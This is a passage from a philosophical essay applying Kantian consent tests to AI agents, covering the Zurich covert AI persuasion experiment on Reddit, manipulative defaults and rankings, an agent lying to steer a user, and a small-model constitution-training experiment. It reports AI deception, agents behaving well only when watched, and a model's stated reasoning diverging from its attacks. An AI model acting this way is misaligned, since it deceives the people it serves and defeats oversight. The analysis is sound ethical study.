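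The company may have believed in good faith that she agreed. Kleingeld describes a careful medical researcher who gets consent from all her test subjects except one, whose identical twin impersonates her and agrees in her place. Kleingeld holds that the researcher doesn't use this subject merely as a means, because the researcher was deceived through no fault of her own. The company could offer a similar excuse for relying on the agent's answer, but the excuse would be poor if the company knew that agents accept almost any terms to finish a task and had designed its form to take advantage of this.

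A rational consent test would count a broad grant of permission as covering anything the user had sufficient reason to accept. This is too generous, even if the agent has excellent judgement. Suppose a user asks her agent only to deal with her email, which includes job offers from two firms, and she has sufficient reason to accept either. If the agent accepts one, it has made a choice she could rationally have made, but it has gone beyond what she asked it to do.

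## Presuming or overriding consent, from emergencies to AI systems that shape choices

Unlike the user with two job offers, who can tell her agent which one she wants, a jogger who has collapsed in a park can't communicate at all. Her heart has stopped, and she will die unless a passer-by resuscitates her at once. Nearly everyone thinks he should, although she has not agreed and can't stop him. Philosophers disagree about why he doesn't need her actual consent, and their explanations have different consequences for people who can refuse.

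### The collapsed jogger

On Kleingeld's original account, the passer-by doesn't use the jogger, so he can't be using her merely as a means. Irina Schumski replied that this seemed "the wrong resource" and that Kleingeld ought to deal with the missing consent. The objection has some force, because by Kleingeld's definition a man who drags a protesting hiker off a mountain for her own safety doesn't use her either. So the definition can't explain why he needs the hiker's agreement when the passer-by doesn't need the jogger's.

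Kleingeld has since added that the passer-by may presume the jogger's consent, because we generally assume that people who suddenly collapse want to go on living. She thinks making this assumption is better than alternatives such as rolling dice or letting people die unless there is clear proof that they want to live. Contrary evidence, such as a living will that refuses resuscitation, can defeat the presumption. A man who revives the jogger to become famous may presume that she wants to live, but not that she wants to serve his fame, so he may not post pictures of himself with his hands on her chest.

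This is sensible, but it changes Kleingeld's account. A court that presumes a defendant is innocent doesn't know whether he did it, whereas the passer-by knows that the jogger hasn't consented and is guessing whether she would. So Kleingeld makes an exception to the requirement of genuine actual consent by letting a reasonable guess about what someone would say replace what she has said. The exception is small because it ends when the jogger wakes up.

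Formosa (2014), in *Dignity and Respect*, builds exceptions into the test itself. On this reading of Kant, two people can consent to an action if both can make it their end that the action take place on terms they both understand. Two chess players each want to win, but they share the end of playing chess. Someone who refuses to play has made it her end not to, so her refusal normally settles the matter. Formosa allows three exceptions:

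- Others may sometimes act for a person who is unable to consent, such as the jogger.
- A refusal doesn't cancel an authority that someone already has, such as a police officer's authority to arrest a criminal.
- Agreement gives no authority for some acts, such as keeping a slave.

Formosa thinks the jogger rationally *must* consent, because she has a duty to herself to preserve her rational capacities and only resuscitation will do that, so the passer-by doesn't have to consider whether the jogger enjoys her life.

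Fahmy objects that this reasoning seems to apply equally to people who are awake and refuse treatment. Formosa accepts part of this. In an example from Parfit, a woman is about to kill herself because of a depression that will soon lift. Formosa thinks a bystander may stop her even if she objects, because she may not destroy her rational capacities for something she merely desires. That seems right in her case, but his argument is harder to apply to a patient who calmly refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If her faith counts as a mere desire, her doctors may apparently force the transfusion on her. A living will raises the same problem, because the person who signed it has refused treatment that, on this view, she must accept.

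Fahmy prefers to say that we owe care to people whose agency is impaired. We should protect them from immediate harm and, if possible, restore their ability to decide, much as we would look after a child. The passer-by must at least call for help. Since this duty concerns people who can't decide for themselves, it doesn't permit anyone to override a competent adult. But Fahmy calls the duty consent-insensitive. Taken strictly, this would mean that a living will couldn't release an ambulance crew from the duty to resuscitate. Fahmy leaves open what such documents can do. A more natural view would be that we owe people rescue unless they have released us beforehand, which is very close to Kleingeld's presumption.

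### Treatment and research in an emergency

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and badly injured. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment could save him, so she uses him in a study of a new technique for preventing blood loss. Kerstein thinks actual consent accounts wrongly imply that she uses him merely as a means. Defenders of these accounts can't reply that she doesn't use him at all, because his results will serve her study.

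Kleingeld answers by separating the treatment from the research. The physician may presume that the patient consents to a treatment that is his only chance of survival, but it doesn't follow that he consents to being in the study. She says researchers ordinarily ask for this consent as soon as they can and remove the patient's data if he refuses.

This works well if he wakes up. If he dies, nobody can ask him, and presuming that he wanted to live doesn't show that he wanted to contribute to science. Formosa's argument and Fahmy's duty of care also cover the treatment but not the study. Parfit's test is easier to pass, since the patient has sufficient reason to agree to both if being in the study adds no burden for him. It would be harder to pass if the physician assigned treatments by lottery, because he might then have received the old one, which she believed would fail.

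Presuming consent also requires that there was no way to ask in time. Oliver Sensen describes a "quick thinker" who forcibly moves other people for his own purposes, but in a way that happens to benefit them. Kleingeld answers that he should have asked. If there had been no time, she says, one could perhaps argue for presuming consent.

### The miser's refusal

Suppose a rich miser refuses to give money for famine relief, although he has a duty to help people in need. On Blöser's account, as Kleingeld understands it, his refusal doesn't make it wrong to take his money. It would then be right to take money from misers for a good cause, though still wrong to take it from generous people to enrich ourselves, so the duty not to steal would no longer be strict.

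A defender of rational consent can borrow an answer from Formosa. The duty to help others is an imperfect duty: it requires us to adopt a general end but leaves us some choice about whom to help, when and how. The miser must care about other people's needs, but he isn't rationally required to give this sum to this cause today. So he doesn't rationally have to agree to our taking it, and his refusal stands.

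This is a good answer for Kantians who ask what the miser *must* accept, but it doesn't help Parfit, who asks whether the miser would have *sufficient* reason to agree. A rich man surely has sufficient reason to give a little money to save lives, so Parfit would have to condemn the theft on other grounds, which his principle allows.

Sometimes a duty to help requires a specific action. Suppose a child is drowning, and the miser has the only rope and won't throw it or lend it. Formosa's account leaves room for this case, because it says only that duties of this kind *usually* don't demand specific actions. Most people would grab the rope. But on Kleingeld's account, taking the rope uses its owner, and it is never justified to use a person against his objections, even for an end that morality requires. She would tell us to find another way to save the child, even though this case offers none.

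She has a better answer about poverty. In Kant's view, a just state provides for people who can't meet their own basic needs, so that they don't have to depend on charity or on what she calls "moral vigilantism". The miser then pays taxes under laws that bind everyone, so nobody has to break into his house.

### When a million lives are at stake

If other reasons can outweigh the prohibition on using people merely as means, as Kerstein proposes, saving a child's life may justify grabbing the rope and using the miser, without pretending that he agreed. The same reasoning might allow us to use one person without consent to save a million from a nuclear fire.

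Parfit's test might permit the same act, but for a different reason. The one person would have sufficient reason to agree, so her lack of actual consent would be no objection. On Kerstein's view, it remains an objection, but a million lives outweigh it. The difference matters if she survives, because apologising to her and compensating her would make sense if we had overridden a claim she really had, but would be odd if we had only done what she had reason to accept. Most people would probably feel that they owed her something, which favours Kerstein's view.

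The main difficulty is saying how much is enough. Many people who would use one person to save a million would not drop White through the trapdoor to save five, and the idea of outweighing gives us no way to find the limit between those numbers. Outweighing is also the wrong explanation of the jogger's case, because the passer-by doesn't owe her an apology for saving her life.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

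In April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich defended an experiment on people who had never agreed to take part, citing its "high societal importance".

They had carried it out on r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the social media site Reddit with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers replied to posts from semi-automated accounts without saying that AI had written the comments. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three treatments, to which they assigned posts at random:

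- Generic: language models saw only the post.
- Personalised: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model had guessed them from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community style: a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 after discarding those that were later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-style replies 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls and deleted posts,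 so these rates may not be reliable. Even if they are, they suggest that profiling the posters made replies very little more persuasive than generic ones.

The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the moderators, the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

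A university ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand, warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Ho (2025), in the Washington Post, reported that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers nevertheless broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and later apologised for it. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to replies based on guesses about who the posters were, without going back to the committee.

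The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. According to Swissinfo, the ethics committee plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before experiments on their platforms.

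The people who posted on r/ChangeMyView had agreed to have others argue with them, but not to take part in a study or to let software guess their ethnicity. Kleingeld requires people's consent to both how they are used and for what end, and the researchers had consent to neither. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst similarly says that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks even if these are low.

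The experiment also fails the possible consent test. By Korsgaard's test, nobody can assent to an act that depends on their ignorance, and the researchers said that revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

The rational consent test gives a less clear verdict. Parfit could say that someone arguing about teachers' pay had sufficient reason to consent, since they lost a few minutes to a well-written reply and it is useful for everyone to know how persuasive AI can be. A rape survivor who confided in an account that posed as another victim would have a much stronger reason to refuse. Kantians such as Papadaki could object in both cases that the deception conflicts with respect for humanity.

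The experiment may pass the shared ends test. The researchers' proximate end was to find out whether their replies changed people's minds, which most posters could want too. If it does pass, Kerstein's hybrid account doesn't condemn it either. This is hard to accept, since the posters' main complaint is that nobody asked them. Fahmy's account can explain the complaint if researchers have a duty not to experiment on people without their consent, as stated in codes of research ethics.

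The researchers could not rely on presumed consent because, unlike someone who finds a person unconscious, they were able to ask. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The researchers might have feared a refusal, or worried that people would behave differently if they knew, but neither concern would justify presuming consent.

It is also hard to argue that the study's importance outweighed the objection. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also studied covert influence by AI, but its participants had consented to the study procedures, though they didn't know that the AI had a hidden incentive. An ethics board had approved this deception, and the researchers explained it to the participants at the end. The Zurich researchers complain in their abstract that participants who know they are being observed may not behave naturally. That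 is a real disadvantage, but avoiding it matters far less than saving a million lives.

### Defaults, rankings and open persuasion

AI systems often influence choices without lying. An assistant that books train tickets has to list the trains in some order, and people are more likely to notice the first one. Requiring consent to the order of every list would be absurd, because the request for consent would also have to put one answer first.

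Suppose the assistant adds a $2 seat reservation to every booking, shows the charge clearly and lets the user remove it with one tap. This default passes the possible consent test because the user can easily refuse it. It passes the rational consent and shared ends tests if she has reason to want a reserved seat and the charge would not disrupt her plans. On Fahmy's account, it is permissible unless the company owes her an unreserved ticket by default.

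The verdict under actual consent depends on whom the default serves. If its only purpose is to get her a seat, the assistant is helping her and not using her. If the company earns a commission, she also serves the company's end, and Kleingeld requires her agreement. She has given it if she saw the charge and paid. If she never looked, her silence is weak evidence of agreement, though a customer who knows that the assistant adds small extras may have accepted this as a general policy.

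The economist Antoinette Baujard raises a deeper problem about such defaults in her discussion of libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Following Alain Marciano, she argues that its supporters don't take seriously enough that people haven't consented to the *conditions* under which they choose. These conditions would hardly matter if people were perfectly rational, but a default is useful to a company or government because many people won't change it.

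An easy opt-out is therefore not always enough. A useful question is whether the default would still serve its purpose if everyone noticed and understood it. The seat reservation probably would, since plenty of people want a seat, but a pre-ticked box allowing the sale of someone's health data probably wouldn't. A company that counts on people overlooking the box is relying on their ignorance, which Korsgaard's test forbids.

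Suppose an assistant ranks a hotel first because it pays the highest commission, but tells the user it is the best match for her. She can choose another hotel, but like the customer with the broken refrigerator, she can't refuse the deception because she doesn't know about it. If the assistant labels the hotel as an advertisement, she is no longer deceived and can judge the recommendation for herself.

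Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar line between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. All the readings permit an honest argument that someone has chosen to hear, though such an argument can still be very powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. In one study, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

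The AI's advantage seems to have come from presenting more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. This makes Simon's distinction harder to apply, because a person who receives twenty claims in a minute is free to inspect them but can't realistically do so. A defender of possible consent might reasonably require the AI to slow down when someone asks it to.

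Persuaders may lose less influence by being open than one might expect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The small effect of the secret persuasion matters to Parfit's test, since people have less reason to refuse something that hardly affects them, but not to the tests of actual and possible consent, because someone who secretly tries to change your mind has left you out of the decision even if he fails.

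### Steering people towards their own goals

Hidden influence may seem more innocent when it serves a goal the person already has. Suppose a woman tells her AI agent that she wants to save $300 a month. On the 28th, she asks it to book an expensive restaurant. The agent finds a free table but tells her the restaurant is full, so she cooks at home and meets her target.

The agent passes the shared ends test because she shares its proximate end of keeping her within her budget. It may also pass Parfit's test, since she has sufficient reason to skip one dinner. But it fails the tests of actual and possible consent, if they apply, because she asked for help with saving and did not agree to be lied to about restaurants. Like the stranger forced at gunpoint to call an ambulance, she shares the end but has a complaint about the means.

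Kleingeld can't easily condemn the lie as using the woman merely as a means. The agent lies for the woman's sake, so by Kleingeld's definition it is no more using her than the passer-by is using the jogger. Kleingeld would have to say instead that the agent fails to treat the woman as an end. Formosa objects more directly that even if we are right about what belongs to someone's conception of happiness, we may not coerce her or wrongly bypass her consent to bring it about. The woman may decide that tonight's dinner is worth missing the target for.

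An honest agent could remind her of the target and offer to book the table anyway. She could also ask it in advance to refuse such bookings and to ignore her protests until the end of the month. It would then be acting on her actual consent, even while she complained. But she would be wise to keep a way to cancel the arrangement, since the agent can't tell an ordinary dinner from her sister's farewell.

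### Predicting the answer

An agent that knew someone well enough might not need to ask her anything. The idea is most attractive in medicine, where relatives often decide for patients who can't speak. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed earlier studies and found that these surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose training a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict what the patient would choose.

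Studies of how well language models predict individuals give mixed results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer survey questions in their place. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, compared people with AI copies of them on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. Predicting someone's survey answers is also different from knowing whether she would want to live on a ventilator.

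But if predictions became almost perfect, Kerstein's version of the shared ends test could accommodate them most easily, because it already depends on whether a person *would* give up her plans if she knew the effects of the agent's success, and a reliable prediction would show this. For Parfit's test, a prediction of what the patient would choose is only indirect evidence, because the test concerns what she would have sufficient reason to choose. She might well refuse something she had sufficient reason to accept.

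In an emergency, Kleingeld could use a model's prediction about a patient to support or defeat the presumption of consent. If the patient had often written that she would hate to live on a ventilator, her doctors would have a reason not to presume that she wants one. Formosa is more cautious, saying that *perhaps* we may sometimes act on what a person would have authorised, but only if she can't consent. A prediction should also give way to a clear living will, because the will records the patient's own decision.

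On Kleingeld's account, an agent can't replace a person's answer with a prediction when someone can ask her. If it acts on a predicted "yes", its use of her depends on its own calculation, and she has no part in the decision. Even if the agent is right every time, she is like the slave whose master always happens to give him the tasks he would have chosen. O'Neill has a similar objection, that a person has no chance to refuse if nobody waits for her answer.

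Requiring actual consent is less strict in everyday life than it may sound, because people can give standing permission. A man who has been married for thirty years orders his wife's coffee without asking, and she doesn't mind because she has let him do this for years and can send the coffee back. A user could give her agent similar permission by telling it to act on its predictions for purchases under $20 that she can return. The agent would then have her actual consent to a policy, and its accuracy would matter because she had chosen to rely on it. Someone who wants a model to speak for her in hospital could likewise say so while she is well, and decide then whether it may read her private messages to learn what she would want.

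## Whether the wrong lies in the agent's reasoning or in the act, and what that means for machines

An AI agent might wait for its user's permission because its reasoning gives weight to her decision, or only because its developer made waiting the easiest way to finish a task. She gets the same treatment either way. Philosophers disagree about whether "merely as a means" describes the treatment or the reasoning behind it, and their answers affect whether Kant's prohibition can apply to a machine.

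### Taking "merely" literally

Parfit's rough definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, takes Kant's phrase "merely as a means" in its ordinary English sense of as a tool and nothing more. On his definition, we treat a person merely as a means if we use her, regard her as "a mere instrument or tool", and would do to her whatever best served our aims. A kidnapper who would do anything to his victim for the ransom fits this definition.

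In Parfit's example, a gangster buys coffee from a barista and thinks of her as a device for producing it. He would rob her if that suited him better, but this time paying is less trouble. On Parfit's definition, he treats her merely as a means. But he has paid her for the coffee, so Parfit criticises his attitude and not his purchase.

The American philosopher Robert Audi (2016) defines mere use by the agent's motives. For Audi, someone treats a person merely as a means if he acts towards her from instrumental motives, has no concern for any other aspect of what he is doing, and is disposed not to acquire such a concern. The last condition excludes ordinary thoughtlessness. A commuter may buy a ticket without giving the clerk a thought, but she would call for help if the clerk fainted. The gangster meets the condition because he would leave a barista who fainted and look for another café.

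Both definitions have trouble with Kant's own example of the false promiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one who has some scruples. He wouldn't murder the lender's family for the money, and he wouldn't lie if the loss were likely to bankrupt the lender. He has some concern for the lender and there are things he would not do to him, so neither definition seems to count him as treating the lender merely as a means, though Kant plainly thought that a false promiser does.

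Parfit can accept this result because he can condemn the lie on other principles. But his reading leaves the prohibition with a very small role, since it counts against a man who pays for his coffee but not against a swindler who is fond of his victim. People who complain that someone "just used" them don't usually withdraw the complaint when they learn that he would not have murdered them to get what he wanted.

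### A threat that sounds like a joke

T. M. Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means, that is, what it shows about how the agent regards other people. On his view, an agent's attitude affects the meaning of an act but usually not its permissibility. Suppose your brother visits you in hospital only because he hopes to inherit your house. If you find out, you learn something painful about him, but he was still allowed to visit. If he also tells you that he came out of affection, he may be doing something wrong, because he is deceiving you.

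An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view. An elderly salesman believes that his company is hiding its latest sales leads from him to push him into retirement. He threatens to tell everyone in the office that the office manager is a lesbian unless she gets him the leads. He reasonably believes that this would damage her reputation. In fact, nearly everyone already knows, and company policy entitles every salesman to the leads on request. She takes the threat for an ill-advised joke and agrees to get them.

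Her agreement is voluntary and informed, since she knows what he wants and why, and the threat plays no part in her decision. So he passes a patient-focused test, which depends only on whether the person used has consented. An agent-focused test might depend instead on whether it was reasonable for him to *believe* that she consented voluntarily. It wasn't, because as far as he could tell, he had frightened her into it. He also fails on Kleingeld's account, since a man who resorts to blackmail has hardly made his use of his colleague conditional on her consent.

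The salesman seems to have done something wrong, though someone who follows Scanlon could say that he has only revealed a faulty attitude. He acted when he threatened a colleague, much as a man acts when he pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes is loaded. If he did wrong, the case also shows that people can wrong someone without harming her, because the manager has lost nothing.

But Scanlon's distinction can survive this. Its defender could hold that the salesman acted wrongly because of what he had reason to believe his words would do to her, whatever he hoped to gain. On this view, a colleague who knew no more than he did and said the same thing as a joke would also have acted wrongly, although we would think better of him. This seems right, and it suggests that "agent-focused" covers two different ideas, the evidence an agent had and the principle it acted on. We can often establish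 what information a machine had without deciding whether it has principles.

### The would-be hero and the honest shopkeeper

Kleingeld judges the act and the reasoning separately, relying on Kant's distinction between acting *in accord with* duty and acting *from* duty. In the *Groundwork*, a shopkeeper charges children the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His act accords with duty, but his maxim is self-interested.

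In Kleingeld's example, a man who wants to become famous roams the parks looking for people he could credibly resuscitate, and he leaves joggers to die if saving them would not add to his glory. When he revives a collapsed jogger, his outward act accords with duty, but he does something impermissible in acting on his maxim. Kleingeld warns against saying simply that he "acts rightly", because this could refer to the resuscitation, to his maxim or to both. Kant similarly holds that people who do the right thing for reasons other than duty deserve "praise and encouragement", but not esteem.

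This view's verdict on the gangster is close to Parfit's. Buying the coffee is unobjectionable as an outward act. But while Parfit criticises the gangster's attitude, Kleingeld would say that the gangster acts impermissibly, because acting on a bad maxim is always wrong.

This doesn't much help the would-be hero kneeling beside the jogger. He can't acquire a better character in the time she has left, so the only useful advice is to start chest compressions. The status of the outward act is what matters to someone deciding what to do in the next minute. His maxim matters more to the next jogger, because he might not stop to help if nobody is there to film him.

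Kleingeld still has to explain how a principle that governs maxims can be used to judge outward acts. Kant doesn't say, and she calls her own answer somewhat tentative. She proposes that duty strictly forbids any act that people can perform only by using someone merely as a means. Suppose two surgeons each take the organs of an unsuspecting healthy man to save several patients, one because he is a utilitarian and the other because he wants the money. Whatever their maxims, both use the man without asking him, so we can condemn the operation without knowing anything more about the surgeon. Kleingeld puts stealing, deceiving people and overcharging children in the same class. The opposite of a forbidden act, such as charging children the regular price, accords with duty whoever does it.

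### The researcher and the twin

Schumski asks how far this focus on the agent goes. On what she calls a "radical" reading, it is enough that the agent believes they have the other person's consent. On a "moderate" reading, the belief must also be true. Kleingeld accepts the radical reading, provided the agent is not to blame for their mistake, and defends it with two cases.

Kleingeld discusses two medical researchers. She clears the first, who is careful, because a test subject's identical twin agreed in the subject's place. The second often cuts corners and experiments on people she believes have not agreed. Without her knowledge, they have all given their consent to her own twin, who kept the records to herself. According to Kleingeld, the second researcher uses them all merely as means, even though they were all willing.

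A bare actual consent test gives the opposite verdict in both cases. Most people would probably side with Kleingeld about which researcher deserves blame. She is less obviously right about who has used someone merely as a means, since the subject in the first case was experimented on without her consent. Kleingeld could answer that the subject's complaint is against her twin. That is fair, though one would also expect the researcher to discard the results on finding out.

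The first case also makes trouble for Kleingeld's class of strictly forbidden acts. Suppose we describe the researcher's outward act as experimenting on a woman who has not consented. The researcher did this without using her merely as a means, so the act can be done without using anyone merely as a means, and the rule doesn't forbid it. Changing the description to "experimenting on someone without asking her" doesn't help, because the researcher asked only her twin. To condemn the careless researcher and clear the careful one, we have to mention what each believed or did to find out. There is nothing wrong with describing acts this way, but it means even the "outward" half of Kleingeld's account includes something about the agent's mind.

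Schumski suspects that on the radical reading, the categorical imperative is "not designed to assess actions at all". She also points out that some acts seem to be strictly forbidden even though they use no one, such as driving much too fast for fun. Kleingeld answers that people can drive like that only on an impermissible maxim, and that Kant allows no latitude about acting on such maxims. The driver violates the positive half of the Formula of Humanity because he fails to treat others as ends. Kleingeld's account therefore assesses actions, but only through the maxims on which someone could perform them.

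Sensen would avoid the difficulty by leaving maxims out. According to Kleingeld, he holds that the Formula of Humanity concerns observable conduct, and that other people's maxims matter to us mainly when those people are friends, family or close associates. This is partly true of everyday life, since few customers care why a shopkeeper is honest. It is harder to defend as a reading of Kant, because Kant restates the formula as a limit on every maxim, and one of his four examples is a man whose maxim is never to help anyone, strangers included.

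### Whether a machine can have a maxim

If Sensen is right, the prohibition applies to AI agents fairly easily, because anyone can observe what they do. On Kleingeld's reading, it applies only if they have maxims. She also defines use in terms of the agent's own reasoning, so an AI agent that does no practical reasoning never uses anyone, even if it misleads many strangers.

Other accounts face the same problem. On Kerstein's definition, an agent uses a person only if the agent *intends* that person's presence or participation to contribute to some end. If machines have no intentions, they don't use anyone, so even a test that looks only at whether the victim consented doesn't apply to them.

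One response is to look for the maxim in the people behind the machine. A pickpocket who trains a monkey to steal wallets uses the wallets' owners merely as means, whatever the monkey intends. Similarly, a company that lets its agent lie to strangers because lying gets results acts on much the same maxim as Kant's borrower. If the company never wanted the lies but didn't bother to test for them, it resembles Kleingeld's negligent mine owner, who poisons a neighbour's well out of indifference but doesn't use her. If it took every reasonable precaution and the agent lied anyway, the company may have done nothing wrong.

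In this last case, nobody has used the stranger merely as a means. It would be odd to tell that to an open-source maintainer who has spent a day arguing with fake colleagues. A falling branch could also hurt him without anyone being at fault, but here something invented people to persuade him. That difference is a good reason to look for another response, though not a decisive one, since we may be inclined to see a mind behind anything that argues with us.

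We can apply Kleingeld's class of strictly forbidden acts to AI agents without taking a view about machine minds. If a *human being* could not have done what the agent did without using someone merely as a means, developers shouldn't build agents that do it. Tricking a maintainer with invented identities fails this test, and so does secretly copying patients' records for a study. The test doesn't rule out software that orders a coffee without any regard for the barista, which seems right, because people don't feel slighted by a vending machine.

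The remaining possibility is that AI agents do have something like maxims. We might find them in at least three places: the rules a developer has written for the agent, the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts, and the pattern in what it does across many situations. These can be far less consistent with one another in a machine than their counterparts are in a person of good character.

A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour, even though it seems the best candidate for the model's maxim because it is the closest thing to a record of someone deliberating. When the AI Security Institute replayed the Mythos 5 incident, the model's stated belief that its targets were simulated did little to explain its attacks. Yet if its written reasoning were its maxim, we would have to say that it was using what it believed was part of a simulation, and so was not using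 a person at all.

People also give false accounts of their motives, sometimes sincerely, and Kant thought that nobody could be certain of acting from duty. But investigators can test software in a way they can't test people. They can run the same agent hundreds of times and change one fact at a time: whether the person has agreed, whether a refusal would make the task impossible, whether anyone seems to be watching. An agent that stops whenever someone refuses, even if it then fails the task, makes its use of people conditional on their consent in the plainest sense. If it stops only when it suspects a test, its restraint depends on being watched.

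Such experiments can't show whether the agent stops *as a matter of moral principle*, which Kleingeld also requires. An agent might stop every time because its training rewarded stopping, and it is unclear what would have to be true of an agent for it to stop because persons are ends in themselves. Anyone who applies this requirement strictly may have to conclude either that AI agents use people merely as means all the time or that the concept doesn't apply to them.

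A less mysterious reason to care about a machine's principles is reliability. Kleingeld explains that Kant wanted people to act on moral maxims so that their outward acts would reliably accord with duty, not only when it suited them. This reason applies to an AI agent even if it deserves neither esteem nor blame. An agent that has learned to ask permission only in situations like those in its training may not ask in a new one, so the people it deals with there will want to know what principles, if any, guide it.

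### Rules that developers write

Kant addresses the Formula of Humanity to "you", the person deciding what to do. Some developers now address machines in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written primarily for Claude, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic trains the models on this vision and calls the document the "final authority" on it. The text uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human writing went into its training. This expectation is about what will shape Claude's behaviour, and it could be correct even if Claude has no maxims in Kant's sense.

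Anthropic also concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. So its rules are good evidence of the company's maxims but weaker evidence of the model's. They also don't fully fit every model, since Anthropic has built some for specialised uses. A stranger who receives a message from an AI agent usually can't tell which model sent it, let alone which rules its developer wrote.

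The Decoder quotes a passage on helpfulness that tells Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them." Of the four readings, the passage comes closest to actual consent, because it leaves the decision to the user rather than making it depend on what she would have sufficient reason to accept. The passage counts against the agent that lies to a woman that a restaurant is full to keep her within her budget.

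The passage concerns users, however. According to The Decoder, the constitution distinguishes several kinds of principal whose instructions Claude should weigh, including Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use them. A botanist who gets an unwanted message from an agent is none of these. It is reasonable that she can't instruct the agent, because she has no authority over its task. But if she asks it to leave her alone, she is refusing to let it use her, and on an actual or possible consent test that refusal decides the matter. A ranking of whose instructions count therefore can't replace a rule about consent, because an agent could follow every principal in the right order and still treat everyone else merely as means.

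### Four constitutions for a small model

An experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, gives some idea of what happens when the rules include Kant's prohibition. They wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The first is consequentialist, the second is deontological (based on duties and largely Kantian), and the third draws on Aristotle's account of the virtues. The fourth, for a "subordinate" agent, draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and tells the agent to take its goals from human authority.

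The seventh article of the deontological constitution forbids using anyone merely as a means to advance other people's welfare. It adds that each person's "body, labor, and agency are inviolable without consent." This is close to the bare actual consent test and has the same advantages and drawbacks. It protects White on her trapdoor, however many people are on the track. Read strictly, it also forbids reviving an unconscious jogger and permits a rich man to keep a slave who agreed to the arrangement. The next article requires that nobody could reasonably reject the principles on which an agent acts, which is nearer to rational consent. An agent that tried to follow both articles would need to know which takes priority when a person refuses something she had no good reason to refuse.

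The team started with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They then had a much larger model criticise and rewrite the small model's answers to harmful requests over three rounds, using one constitution at a time. For each constitution, the team trained versions of the small model on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers covered many kinds of harmful request for one version, only harassment for a second, and only illegal acts for a third.

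The team measured safety with 240 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests for help with things like weapons, hacking and disinformation. Another AI model judged whether each reply was harmful. Before the safety training, 92.1% of replies were harmful. The table gives the percentage after the training.

| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of request | Trained only on harassment | Trained only on illegal acts |
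|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Even narrow training made every model far safer on all kinds of request, including those the team had deliberately left out of the training. For example, the deontological model whose training covered only illegal acts gave harmful replies to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7%.

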